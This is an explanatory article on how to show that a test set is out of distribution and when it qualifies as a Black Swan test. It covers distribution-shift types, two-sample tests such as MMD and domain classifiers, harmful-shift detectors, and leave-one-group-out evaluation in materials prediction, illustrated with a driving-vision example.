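# How to show that a test set is out of distribution, and when it counts as a Black Swan test

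## What do "out of distribution" and "Black Swan" mean?

In machine learning, a test set is *out of distribution* (OOD) for a model when its examples come from a different probability distribution than the model's training data. A *Black Swan* is a rare event of extreme impact that prior experience gave no reason to expect. The terms have different meanings, but people who build hard tests for AI systems use both for collections of unusual cases, sometimes interchangeably. Plenty of OOD data is common and harmless, and some rare disasters look exactly like examples in a model's training data.

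### Training, validation and test data

Developers of a supervised model (one that learns from examples with known answers) divide their examples into three sets. The model learns from the training set. The developers compare versions of the model on the validation set and keep the best one. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to judge that version.

Standard practice assumes that all three sets are independent draws from one joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of every pairing of an input *x* with a label *y*, the correct answer for that input. Developers usually make this true by shuffling one pool of data and splitting it. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (Hu, Sang and colleagues, 2021) says they do this because data from the wild are expensive and slow to collect. A test set made this way is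 *in distribution* (ID), and the model's score on it estimates how well the model will do on more data from the same pool.

Suppose a driving-vision model has to decide, for each frame from a car's camera, whether a vehicle blocks the lane ahead. Its developers train it on 1,000,000 road frames and validate it on 10,000 frames from the same pool. Then they test it on 1,000 frames of vehicles lying on their side, such as overturned lorries and a van resting on its door. The model does well on the validation frames and badly on the test frames. These results do not yet show that the model fails out of distribution, or that it failed a Black Swan test.

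### How two distributions can differ

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the joint distributions of the training and test sets, P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder et al., 2012) lists six other names for this idea and notes that the same name is sometimes defined in contradictory ways. It factors the joint distribution as either P(y | x)P(x) or P(x | y)P(y), and defines types of shift according to which factor changes. The examples below come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

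- *Covariate shift*: P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x). A classifier of cats and dogs trains on photographs and then has to label cartoons.
- *Label shift*: P_train(y) ≠ P_test(y), while P_train(x | y) = P_test(x | y). A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms stay the same.
- *Concept shift*: P_train(y | x) ≠ P_test(y | x), while P_train(x) = P_test(x). The usual word for a soft drink changes from one part of the United States to another.

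The sideways vehicles are closest to covariate shift. The frames look different, but the rule that links a frame to its answer is the same, because an overturned lorry still blocks a lane. The label frequencies also change, since most ordinary frames show a clear lane and perhaps all 1,000 test frames show a blocked one. This isn't strictly label shift, because the blocked frames look different from the blocked frames in training. But a model strongly biased towards answering "clear" would do badly on the new set for a reason that has little to do with vehicles on their side.

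The same inequality, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), covers two situations that a tester needs to distinguish. The test set may contain familiar kinds of cases at unfamiliar rates, or it may contain cases outside the *support* of the training distribution. The support is the set of cases with non-zero probability under that distribution, so the process behind the training data could never have produced a case outside it.

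Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a toy example of changed rates in which the input is a single number. Training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, test inputs around −1 and 1, and each cluster is a bell curve with variance 0.5. The label goes from almost always 0 to almost always 1 as the input passes zero. Every number is possible in both sets, so the test set contains no new kind of input. But inputs right at zero, where both labels are equally likely, are about 20 times as common in the test data (the ratio of the two densities there is e³). Even a model that applies the exact labelling rule will therefore be less accurate on the test set.

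A standard remedy for changed rates is to weight each training example by P_test(x)/P_train(x), so that cases more common in the test data than in the training data count for more. As Dive into Deep Learning points out, this fails where P_test(x) > 0 and P_train(x) = 0, because the weight would have to be infinite and the training data has no such examples to reweight.

It is hard to tell whether a test input is new support or only rare within the old support, because support is a property of the process that generated the data, and developers only have a sample. Suppose a vehicle on its side appears in one road frame in ten million. If frames were independent, which consecutive video frames are not, a random sample of 1,000,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. The training set would then lack sideways vehicles even though they were within the support. If the developers had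 instead deleted all accident footage before drawing the sample, the probability of drawing such a frame would be zero and sideways vehicles would be new support, but the developers could end up with the same training set.

### Out of distribution for which model, and in what description

The 1,000 frames are OOD only relative to a particular model's training data. Another company, whose cars film crash sites for insurers, might have thousands of overturned vehicles in its training data, and the same test set would be in distribution for its model. So to claim that a test set is OOD, you have to name the model and know something about its training data, including whether the test frames or near copies of them are in it (*contamination*).

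It also needs a way of describing the data. Almost any two collections of road footage differ pixel by pixel, if only because the cameras differ. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, lets the application determine what "distribution" means, and notes that most work in its field uses the word to mean the set of label categories. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree, with some reserving "OOD" for classes absent from training and others including changes of style or context. Under the narrower definition, the sideways frames would not be OOD, because "vehicle" is a familiar category.

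Whether a test set appears to differ from the training set can depend on how the data are described. In an example from Hu and colleagues, every cat in the training photographs is in a cage or at home, and every dog is on grass or snow. The test photographs break this pattern but use the same four backgrounds equally often. Counting animals and backgrounds separately shows no difference between the two sets, but counting the combinations of animal and background reveals one.

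They ran a similar test in which six networks had to tell men from women in 9,600 photographs of celebrities, with hair colour in place of the background. When the test faces had hair colours that were missing from training, the networks' average accuracy fell from 97.85% on ID data to 87.81%. When the hair colours were the same in both sets but their link with gender changed, it fell from 99.13% to 28.34%, well below what guessing would achieve. Counting hair colours would have missed this second shift, which caused the larger drop. The data sets were small and built to provoke the effect.

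*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) classifies images by how they look and what they mean. Images are "shifted" if they look unlike the training data but keep its labels, and "near OOD" if they look like the training data but belong to other categories. The sideways vehicles would count as shifted. But Mukhoti and colleagues found no agreed, model-independent measure of how near a set is to the training data, and they note that the supply of possible OOD inputs is infinite. *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (Farquhar and Gal, 2022) rejects "a difference in distribution" as an adequate definition. It replaces that definition with four types (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and asks researchers to state which range of shifts a result covers. Farquhar and Gal worry that people may believe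 they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

### Answering correctly and noticing the unfamiliar

"OOD" refers to two research problems. *OOD generalization* means answering correctly on data from another distribution. *OOD detection* means identifying unfamiliar inputs so that the system can slow down or call a person. The driving model generalizes if it outputs "blocked" for the overturned lorry. A detector attached to it succeeds if it flags the frame, whatever the model outputs.

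Some tests can only test detection. For example, one of the standard pairs that Mukhoti and colleagues list is handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and a digit classifier has no right answer for a shoe. Researchers score detection with AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher "unfamiliar" score than a random ID input. By 2022 the best detector scored over 99.5% on another of these pairs, small photographs of objects and photographs of house numbers.

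A detector can recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs well and still be poor at predicting a model's errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the perfect OOD monitor as a function that returns 0 for every input from the training distribution and 1 for everything else, whatever the model answers. Such a monitor would flag an OOD image of an overturned lorry even if the driving model had labelled it correctly, and would miss the model's error on an ordinary frame from the training distribution.

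The 1,000-frame test counts correct answers, so it measures generalization, which is possible only if something learned from the training data still holds in the test data. If all cats were relabeled "dogs" and all dogs "cats", with no change in the pictures, nothing in the training data could warn a model. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses this example to show that learning is impossible under arbitrary shifts. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also notes that no model can generalize to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. Vehicles on their side easily meet this requirement, since they keep their wheels, paint and size, and a human driver recognizes them at once.

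### Black Swans and gray swans

The definitions so far don't include rarity or harm, which come from Taleb (2007). *Prologue to The Black Swan* gives a Black Swan three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people make up explanations that make it seem predictable.

The last attribute concerns what people do after the event, so nobody can check it when putting together a test set. That leaves surprise and impact, and surprise depends on what the observer knows. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, the first section of that prologue, Taleb calls the search for an "objective Black Swan" the most severe mistake his interpreters make. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Whether data is OOD depends on the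 model's training data in much the same way.

This makes the phrase "Black Swan test" problematic, because whoever writes a test case has thought of it, so it can't be a Black Swan for that person. At most it is a *gray swan*, an event that people know is possible but is so rare that the record, or the training data, contains no example. Overturned lorries are a clear example, since any traffic engineer knows that lorries tip over. A test set can still be a Black Swan test relative to the experience behind a particular model, provided that whoever created the test set says so and can show what that experience was.

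Many distribution shifts are neither rare nor harmful. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) calls distribution shifts the norm in deployment, and cites scans from other hospitals' machines and speech in other accents. Some shifts are also trivial. *Dive into Deep Learning* mentions a product recommender that works all winter but keeps recommending Santa hats long after Christmas. That shift happens every year and loses the shop a few sales.

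For rarity without shift, consider a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down, which drivers should disregard. It is one of the road cases that Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, use to show how long the tail of odd situations is. Suppose that one frame in 100,000 shows such a sign. The driving model's training set would contain about ten of them. The case is in distribution, although an error there could cause a crash, and the 10,000 validation frames would most likely not include it even once. (A test set made up entirely of these frames would be shifted, but only in its frequencies.)

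### The call for Black Swan benchmarks

Hendrycks and colleagues brought the term into machine-learning safety with this paper, a research agenda built around four problems. They listed "Black Swan and tail risk robustness" under the first problem, robustness, alongside defence against deliberate attacks. Their motivating example from outside driving was the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements, set off a feedback loop and erased a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They put anomaly detection under a separate problem, monitoring, which matches the distinction between generalization and detection.

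They asked for benchmarks with new, unusual and extreme distribution shifts and long-tail events, preferably ones that are hard even for humans. They would accept simulated data if it kept the structure of real tail events. They wanted tests to cover more than classification, including agents that competently carry out the wrong task and interactive environments where random shocks permanently change what happens next. They also wanted benchmark builders to favour "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, over "mild" ones.

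That preference is sensible for finding weaknesses, but if a case got into the set because accuracy dropped sharply on it, the drop cannot afterwards serve as evidence that the case is OOD, let alone a Black Swan. The organizers of a 2020 data challenge came close to this. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* recounts that they rewarded participants for finding images that models misclassify, received 13,000 submissions, and used the challenge to build what they called a "black-swan benchmark test set". The criterion was misclassification, so an everyday picture of no consequence to anyone could meet it.

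The developers of the driving model are better placed, because they chose their 1,000 frames by what the frames show. They still have to prove three claims before they can say that the model failed a Black Swan test.

1. *The data differ.* The sideways frames must come from another distribution than the training frames, in a description that matters for the task. Two-sample tests, which ask whether two samples share a distribution, bear on this claim alone.
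2. *The difference causes the failure.* The *performance gap* is the score on ID data minus the score on the test set in question. If bystanders took the sideways pictures on their phones at night, darkness and blur could account for the whole gap, and the same model might recognize an overturned lorry perfectly well at noon.
3. *The cases are rare and costly.* The evidence for this lies outside the model, in how often vehicles end up on their side in a traffic lane and in what happens when a car fails to stop for one.

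## How can the difference between two data sets be measured?

Any two finite samples differ a little, even two halves of one shuffled pool. To support the claim that the sideways frames come from another distribution, the driving model's developers have to show that these frames differ from ordinary road frames by more than chance would explain. A two-sample test checks for this. It doesn't measure how large the difference is or show whether it has anything to do with vehicles lying on their side, so those questions need other measures.

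### The two-sample test, step by step

A two-sample test starts from the *null hypothesis* that both samples come from the same distribution (P = Q). *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) breaks the procedure into four steps.

1. Choose a significance level α, usually 0.05. This is the rate of false alarms that the tester will accept.
2. Compute a *statistic*, a single number that tends to be small when P = Q and large when P ≠ Q.
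3. Compute the *p-value*, the probability of getting a statistic at least this large if P = Q.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below α.

If the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis that the two distributions are the same, they may still differ. The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. With few examples, the power can be low even for a large shift.

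The third step requires knowing how the statistic behaves when the null hypothesis is true. A *permutation test* estimates this from the data. Suppose the developers compare 500 validation frames with 500 sideways frames. They pool the 1,000 frames, split them at random into two groups of 500, and compute the statistic, repeating the split 999 times. If P = Q, the real split is equivalent to another random split, so its statistic should not stand out. The p-value is (b + 1)/(999 + 1), where b is the number of random splits with a statistic at least as large as the real one. If b = 0, the p-value is 0.001. According to *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024), this method keeps the false-alarm rate at α for any finite sample size.

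This guarantee assumes that the frames are independent, and video frames usually aren't. If the 500 sideways frames come from 12 crash scenes, the real division keeps each scene together while the random divisions split it up, so the real division will tend to stand out even if nothing about the 12 scenes is unusual. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that permutations have to preserve the structure of the data, or false alarms become more frequent. For road video, this means shuffling whole drives instead of single frames.

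### Maximum mean discrepancy

When each example is a single number, a common measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and their combinations matter, so testers often use *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) instead.

MMD needs a *kernel*, a function k(a, b) that scores how similar two examples are. A common one is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 as they get further apart. The constant σ sets what counts as far, and many testers set it to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. For examples x₁, …, x_m from one set and y₁, …, y_n from the other, the estimate is:

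MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)

In words, this is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two. Suppose the average similarity is 0.40 between two validation frames, 0.46 between two sideways frames, and 0.38 between one of each. Then MMD² = 0.40 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.10. If both sets came from one distribution, all three averages would estimate the same quantity and the result would be close to zero. The name comes from a geometric view of the same calculation, in which the kernel implicitly places every example in a space with very many dimensions and MMD is the distance between the mean positions of the two sets.

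With a *characteristic* kernel, MMD responds to any difference between two joint distributions, as Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. This includes changes only in which features occur together, as with the caged cats and the dogs on grass.

An MMD² of 0.10 is hard to interpret on its own. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that values from different kernels are not comparable, so 0.10 under one kernel may represent a smaller difference than 0.02 under another. The value also depends on what the kernel compares. Distances between raw pixels depend heavily on brightness and framing, so testers often compute MMD on features from a neural network.

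### The domain classifier

A *domain classifier* is a model trained to tell which of two data sets an example came from. If the sets share a distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance on examples it wasn't trained on, so higher accuracy on those examples means the distributions differ.

The developers of the driving model train a domain classifier on 500 of their sideways frames and 500 validation frames, and hold back the other 500 sideways frames and another 500 validation frames. On these 1,000 held-back frames, the classifier identifies the source of 56%. Under the null hypothesis every answer is a coin flip, which has a variance of 0.25, so the accuracy over 1,000 frames has a standard deviation of √(0.25/1000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The result is therefore

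z = 0.06 / √(0.25/1000) ≈ 3.8

standard deviations above chance. A guesser would do this well less than once in 10,000 tries, so the developers can reject the null hypothesis.

The classifier's 56% accuracy also measures how large the difference is. Doubling its excess over chance gives 0.12, an estimate of the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses a measure of this kind to compare the conditions of road tests. The 0.12 is a low estimate because a better classifier might find more of the difference. A person could separate overturned lorries from ordinary traffic almost perfectly, so the 56% probably reflects a weak classifier trained on only 1,000 frames.

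Whether the classifier's accuracy is statistically significant depends on the number of held-back frames. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 56% would produce a significant result about 98% of the time with 1,000 held-back frames, but only about a third of the time with 100. With a million, an accuracy of 50.1% would be significant (z = 2), although a difference that small would rarely matter.

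*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two disadvantages of the method. Frames used to train the classifier can't also be used to calculate the test statistic, so the method is unsuitable for small data sets. Counting only whether each answer is right or wrong also reduces statistical power somewhat, because confident and borderline answers count the same.

### A difference that has nothing to do with the task

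If the frames are independent, z ≈ 3.8 shows that the two sets differ, but not that vehicles on their side contribute to the difference. Suppose the pictures of these vehicles come from bystanders' phones, which compress images more strongly than the cars' cameras do. A classifier could then identify 56% of the frames correctly from compression artefacts alone, with the same z and p-value.

The change in label frequencies, from mostly clear lanes to blocked ones, causes a similar problem. A domain classifier that detects any large object ahead would separate the sets well, even if all the lorries were upright.

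Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at which examples the classifier gets right with the most confidence and which features it relies on. If the most confidently identified frames have nothing in common except blur, the classifier is detecting a difference between cameras. To test for orientation, the developers could photograph upright vehicles blocking a lane, with the same phones and on the same roads, and train the classifier to tell those pictures from the sideways ones. The camera and the correct answer would then be the same in both sets, so an accuracy above chance would be much better evidence that orientation makes the difference.

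### What "Failing Loudly" tested in 2018

The choice of representation, such as raw pixels or network features, affects whether a test detects any difference. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) studied this in *Failing Loudly*, the paper people usually cite on the subject. They used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten categories). They split each collection at random and then altered only the test part. They added noise, rotated and zoomed the images, removed examples of one category, or inserted adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier. Most alterations came in several strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the eligible images.

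Then they reduced each image to a short list of numbers in various ways and ran a test at α = 0.05 with between 10 and 10,000 test images. When the list had more than one number, they used either MMD or a separate KS test on each number. Running K tests increases the chance of a false alarm, so they reported a shift only if at least one p-value was below α/K (the *Bonferroni correction*). The table gives the share of simulated shifts that some of the combinations detected.

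| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Label classifier's probabilities, KS tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Domain classifier, binomial test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall was *black box shift detection* (BBSD), which uses an ordinary label classifier trained on the original data. The classifier outputs ten probabilities for each image, one per category, and the KS tests compare these between the two sets. The untrained autoencoder, a network with random weights that compresses an image to 32 numbers, worked best with MMD. Rabanser and colleagues stopped the MMD runs at 1,000 images because the computation kernel methods need grows too quickly with sample size. The domain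 classifier performed poorly with 100 images or fewer and improved as the samples grew.

The strength of the shift affected detection even more. BBSD detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones.

Two of their results show that a statistically significant shift does not prove that a test set is hard. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects from all angles. When half of the angles were used as training data and the other half as test data, the statistical tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also found a shift in the official split of MNIST, which many researchers assume to be random. The sixes in its training set lean slightly to the right, and those in its test set are more open and centred. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but this shift was also harmless.

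### What later work changed

Pullu and colleagues reran the KS and MMD variants and roughly reproduced the published detection rates, with average differences of 0.03 to 0.05. However, the published rates are averages over artificial shifts in small images, and subtle natural shifts can be much harder to detect. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) includes a comparison on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set made by nearly the same procedure as CIFAR-10. With 50 images, BBSD detected the shift in 12% of runs, compared with an average of 47% for 50 images in the 2018 study.

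*Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) argues that no single detector suits every case. Tests on the input features are more sensitive to changes in the inputs, while BBSD was designed for changes in label frequencies. The paper recommends combining them and adapting the significance level to the data set. The 2024 work on medical imaging also combines detectors, running BBSD on the diagnostic model's outputs and MMD on 32 numbers derived from an image encoder's features. For its retina data, it uses between 100 and 1,000 test images.

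BBSD could miss an important shift in the driving model's inputs, because the model outputs only the probability that the lane is blocked. Suppose the model confidently calls overturned lorries "clear". Most ordinary frames are also "clear", so its outputs on the test set could look almost exactly like its outputs on validation data, and BBSD would detect no shift. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that a shift can disappear when many inputs map to the same short list of numbers, but they thought this was very unlikely unless someone caused it deliberately. That may be fair for a model with ten categories, but I don't think it is safe to assume for one that outputs a single probability.

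Very large data sets can cause other problems. Pullu and colleagues injected artificial changes into a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. The KS tests raised an alarm on every batch, changed or not, because some columns behave like record numbers, whose values differ between any two samples drawn in different ways. Like the phone camera, these columns reflect a real difference between the samples that is irrelevant to the question. A fast approximation of MMD did much better, with 80.4% of real changes detected and 3.2% false alarms for strong changes. It too became unreliable when the injection had flipped fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

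### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A p-value or an accuracy doesn't show how two data sets differ. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) splits the difference into two parts and measures each. (A similarly named benchmark for vision-language models, OODBench, uses MMD.) Both parts concern features z that do not determine the label, such as the colour of an aeroplane. Let p and q be the training and test distributions. S is the set of feature values that occur in only one of them, and T is the set of values that occur in both.

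*Diversity shift* measures how much of the data has features that the other set lacks:

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

*Correlation shift* measures how much the link between shared features and labels has changed:

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Both range from 0 to 1. The square root reduces the weight of features that are very rare in either set.

To illustrate diversity shift, suppose every vehicle in the training frames is upright and half the test vehicles are on their side. Orientation does not affect whether a vehicle blocks the lane. "On its side" occurs only in the test set, with probability 0.5, so D_div = ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. For correlation shift, suppose half the frames in each set show brake lights. In training, 95% of frames with brake lights and 5% of frames without them show a blocked lane, and in the test set these percentages are swapped. For each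 of the two feature values, the label probabilities change by 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 in total, and the square root of the product of its probabilities in the two sets is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. D_cor is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1.8) = 0.9, even though both feature values also occur in training.

Real data do not come with a list of features, so Ye and colleagues train a domain classifier to tell the two sets apart. They make every label equally common in both sets so that the classifier can't rely on label frequencies. They then take eight numbers per image from inside the classifier network and estimate how densely each set's images fill the resulting eight-dimensional space. Some of their results follow.

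| Data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from one distribution | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, with one style held out) | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST (digits whose colour is linked to their label, with the link reversed in the test set) | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a newer test set for the ImageNet photographs) | 0.01 | 0.49 |

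The last row is informative because people can hardly tell ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 apart. On this measure, almost none of the difference comes from new kinds of image.

The estimates are rough. Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, received a diversity shift of 1.07 ± 0.80, which is above the theoretical maximum. On PACS, one run with a different network gave 2.68. On Colored MNIST, one network's estimates of correlation shift ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 rounds of training and from 0.82 to 0.98 after 4,000. Ye and colleagues consider the method stable as long as the network has enough capacity, but these figures suggest that values are comparable only if they come from the same network and training. A more basic limit is that the method treats an estimated density below 10⁻¹² as zero, although a sample can't show where the support ends.

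### Tests for harmful shift only

Harmless shifts like the one in COIL-100 are a nuisance for companies that monitor a model in use. Every alarm takes up somebody's time, and with enough data an ordinary two-sample test will raise one for almost any difference. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift doesn't show how it affects the model. The company can't simply measure accuracy either, because correct answers are often late or missing in deployment. Several researchers have therefore built tests that are meant to respond only to harmful shifts.

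*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) introduces D-SOS, whose null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference sample, rather than that the two are equal. Every example gets an outlier score, where higher means worse. The test compares how many examples in each sample exceed a threshold, over a range of thresholds, and gives the most weight to the high ones. The user defines "worse" by choosing the score. A new camera that leaves the driving model as certain as before shouldn't set off an alarm if the score is the model's uncertainty, but it could if the score is a domain classifier's confidence that a frame is new.

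Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if the deployed model can no longer be assumed to generalize to the new data. Their method, Detectron, measures how easily other models can disagree with the deployed one. It trains a new model of the same type on the original training data and rewards it for contradicting the deployed model on the new examples. Agreement on a single training example counts for more than disagreement on all the new examples together, so the new model will disagree only where it can do so without giving up agreement on the training data. Detectron trains up to five such models in sequence, and each works on the new examples where no earlier one has disagreed with the deployed model. The statistic is the share of new examples on which at least one of them disagrees.

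Detectron repeats the exercise 100 times with held-back examples from the original distribution to establish how much disagreement is normal. It raises an alarm if the new examples produce more disagreement than the held-back examples did in 95% of those runs. A variant uses the entropy of the models' combined predictions, which measures how uncertain those predictions are.

The entropy variant needs very few examples. With 10 images from a new hospital in Camelyon17, it detected the shift in 97% of runs, against 42% for the best competing method, a form of MMD with a learned kernel. With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, it detected the shift in 92% of runs, against 4% for a domain classifier. But all three shifts tested lowered accuracy, and the 5% false-alarm rate applies only to data with no shift. The comparison shows that Detectron is sensitive, but does not measure how often it correctly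 does not flag a shift that is real but harmless. Ginsberg and colleagues add that it may miss harmful shifts if the original model's function class (the set of functions that training chooses from) is underspecified. They developed it only for classification. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) has since proposed a different loss function for the disagreeing models, which matters when there are more than two categories.

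Later methods try to estimate the errors themselves. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. The predictions explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the method still found between 40% and 90% of the cases it was designed to find. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which covers models for tabular data, raises an alarm only when there are signals of both a shift and harm. Requiring the second signal can only remove alarms, so it can't make false alarms more frequent.

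Tests that respond to likely failure are less useful to the developers of the driving model, who know the right answer for each of their 1,000 frames and can count the errors. These tests also can't provide the evidence they need that the data differ, because that evidence must not depend on the model doing badly. For the first of their three claims, an ordinary two-sample test on a well-chosen representation is better, as long as they report more than its p-value.

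### What to report

The size of the difference should be reported before the p-value, because a p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the number of samples. For a domain classifier, the size is the accuracy on held-out examples with its margin of error, here 56% plus or minus 3 points. For MMD, it is the MMD value, reported with the kernel and σ.

A report of the difference between two data sets should name the representation used to measure it. The sets can differ in pixels, in the features of a named network or in the driving model's outputs, and they can differ in one of these and not in another. None of these comparisons shows whether a particular test frame has close neighbours among the training frames.

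The number also needs a baseline from data with no shift. The developers can split their training frames at random into two parts, run the same procedure on them, and repeat this many times. If the representation is the driving model's own output, they should split validation frames instead, because the model was fitted to its training frames. The manual for Kamulete's software, *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, warns that comparing scores on fitted data with scores on fresh data makes the test invalid. An official split cannot replace a random one, as the sixes in MNIST show.

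The baseline also depends on how they split the ordinary footage. If they shuffle single frames, the baseline accuracies will mostly fall between 47% and 53%, and 56% will look high by comparison. If they keep whole drives together, each part will have its own streets and weather, and the classifier might reach 55% on ordinary footage alone. An accuracy of 56% on the sideways frames would then be hardly any evidence that they are unusual.

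## When is a held-out group already covered by the training data?

The measures described so far compare whole data sets, so they don't show whether individual test examples have close matches in the training data. Testers often try to rule out such matches by removing every example of one group, such as a chemical element, an image category or a hospital, from the training data and then testing the model on that group alone. But the held-out examples may still resemble ones that stayed in the training data.

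Suppose the driving model's developers delete every frame tagged "overturned vehicle" before training. The remaining frames still show cars tilted on tow trucks, shipping containers on flatbeds and trailers parked across a lane. The network's features for a lorry on its side may lie among its features for these objects.

*Interpolation* means predicting cases that lie among the training examples, and *extrapolation* means predicting cases outside the region those examples cover. A model trained on temperatures from 0 to 20 degrees and from 30 to 40 degrees interpolates at 25 and extrapolates at 60, although its training data include neither temperature.

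### Distance and density

To check coverage, the developers turn every frame into a list of numbers, its *features*. For each test frame, they then calculate either the distance to the nearest training frame or the density of training frames around it. A *kernel density estimate* gives the density by placing a small bell curve on each training frame and averaging the curves' heights at the test frame.

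The distances from validation frames to their nearest training frames provide a baseline. Suppose only 5% of these distances exceed 0.30. If 90% of the sideways frames are more than 0.30 from their nearest training frame, the training data hardly cover them. If only 8% are, the training data already cover most of the group. Each drive again has to go entirely into either training or validation, because near-identical frames in both sets would make the baseline distances too short.

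Nearest-neighbour distance and density can give different results. For example, one overlooked training frame of an overturned van could bring the nearest-neighbour distance of many test frames close to zero while hardly changing the density around them.

Both also depend on the features, so the same held-out element can require extrapolation from one model and only interpolation from another. Some models of materials use a *one-hot* code for chemical elements, a list with a 1 in the element's position and 0 everywhere else. Any two elements are then √2 apart, so chlorine is as far from bromine as it is from iron, and an element left out of training always looks new. A code built from physical attributes, such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, puts chlorine close to bromine. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials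 Property Prediction*, found that replacing one-hot codes with physical ones can significantly improve predictions for OOD materials.

This is a reason to measure coverage in the features that the tested model uses. But a model's internal features can fail to show novelty, just as its outputs can, if the network gives overturned lorries nearly the same features as empty road. Measuring coverage again in the features of an unrelated network would help to detect this.

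### Leaving out elements and crystal structures

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) applied the leave-one-group-out method in more than 700 tasks. Their main analysis concerns formation energy, the energy change per atom when a compound forms from its elements. They used three databases of quantum-mechanical calculations: JARVIS (76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (about a million).

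In each task they removed one group of materials, trained on the rest and tested on the removed group. Chemical groups contained all materials with a given element, or with any element from a given row or column of the periodic table. Structural groups contained all materials with the same space group, point group or crystal system, which are three levels of crystal symmetry. They skipped groups with fewer than 200 materials.

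They compared five models. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees and use human-designed descriptors. GMP is a neural network that works from electron density. ALIGNN is a graph neural network, which represents a crystal as atoms connected by bonds. LLM-Prop is a language model that takes written descriptions of crystals as input.

Their main score was the coefficient of determination:

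R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true energy of a test material, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average true energy in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. With a random split of the Materials Project, ALIGNN scored 0.996 and XGBoost 0.979.

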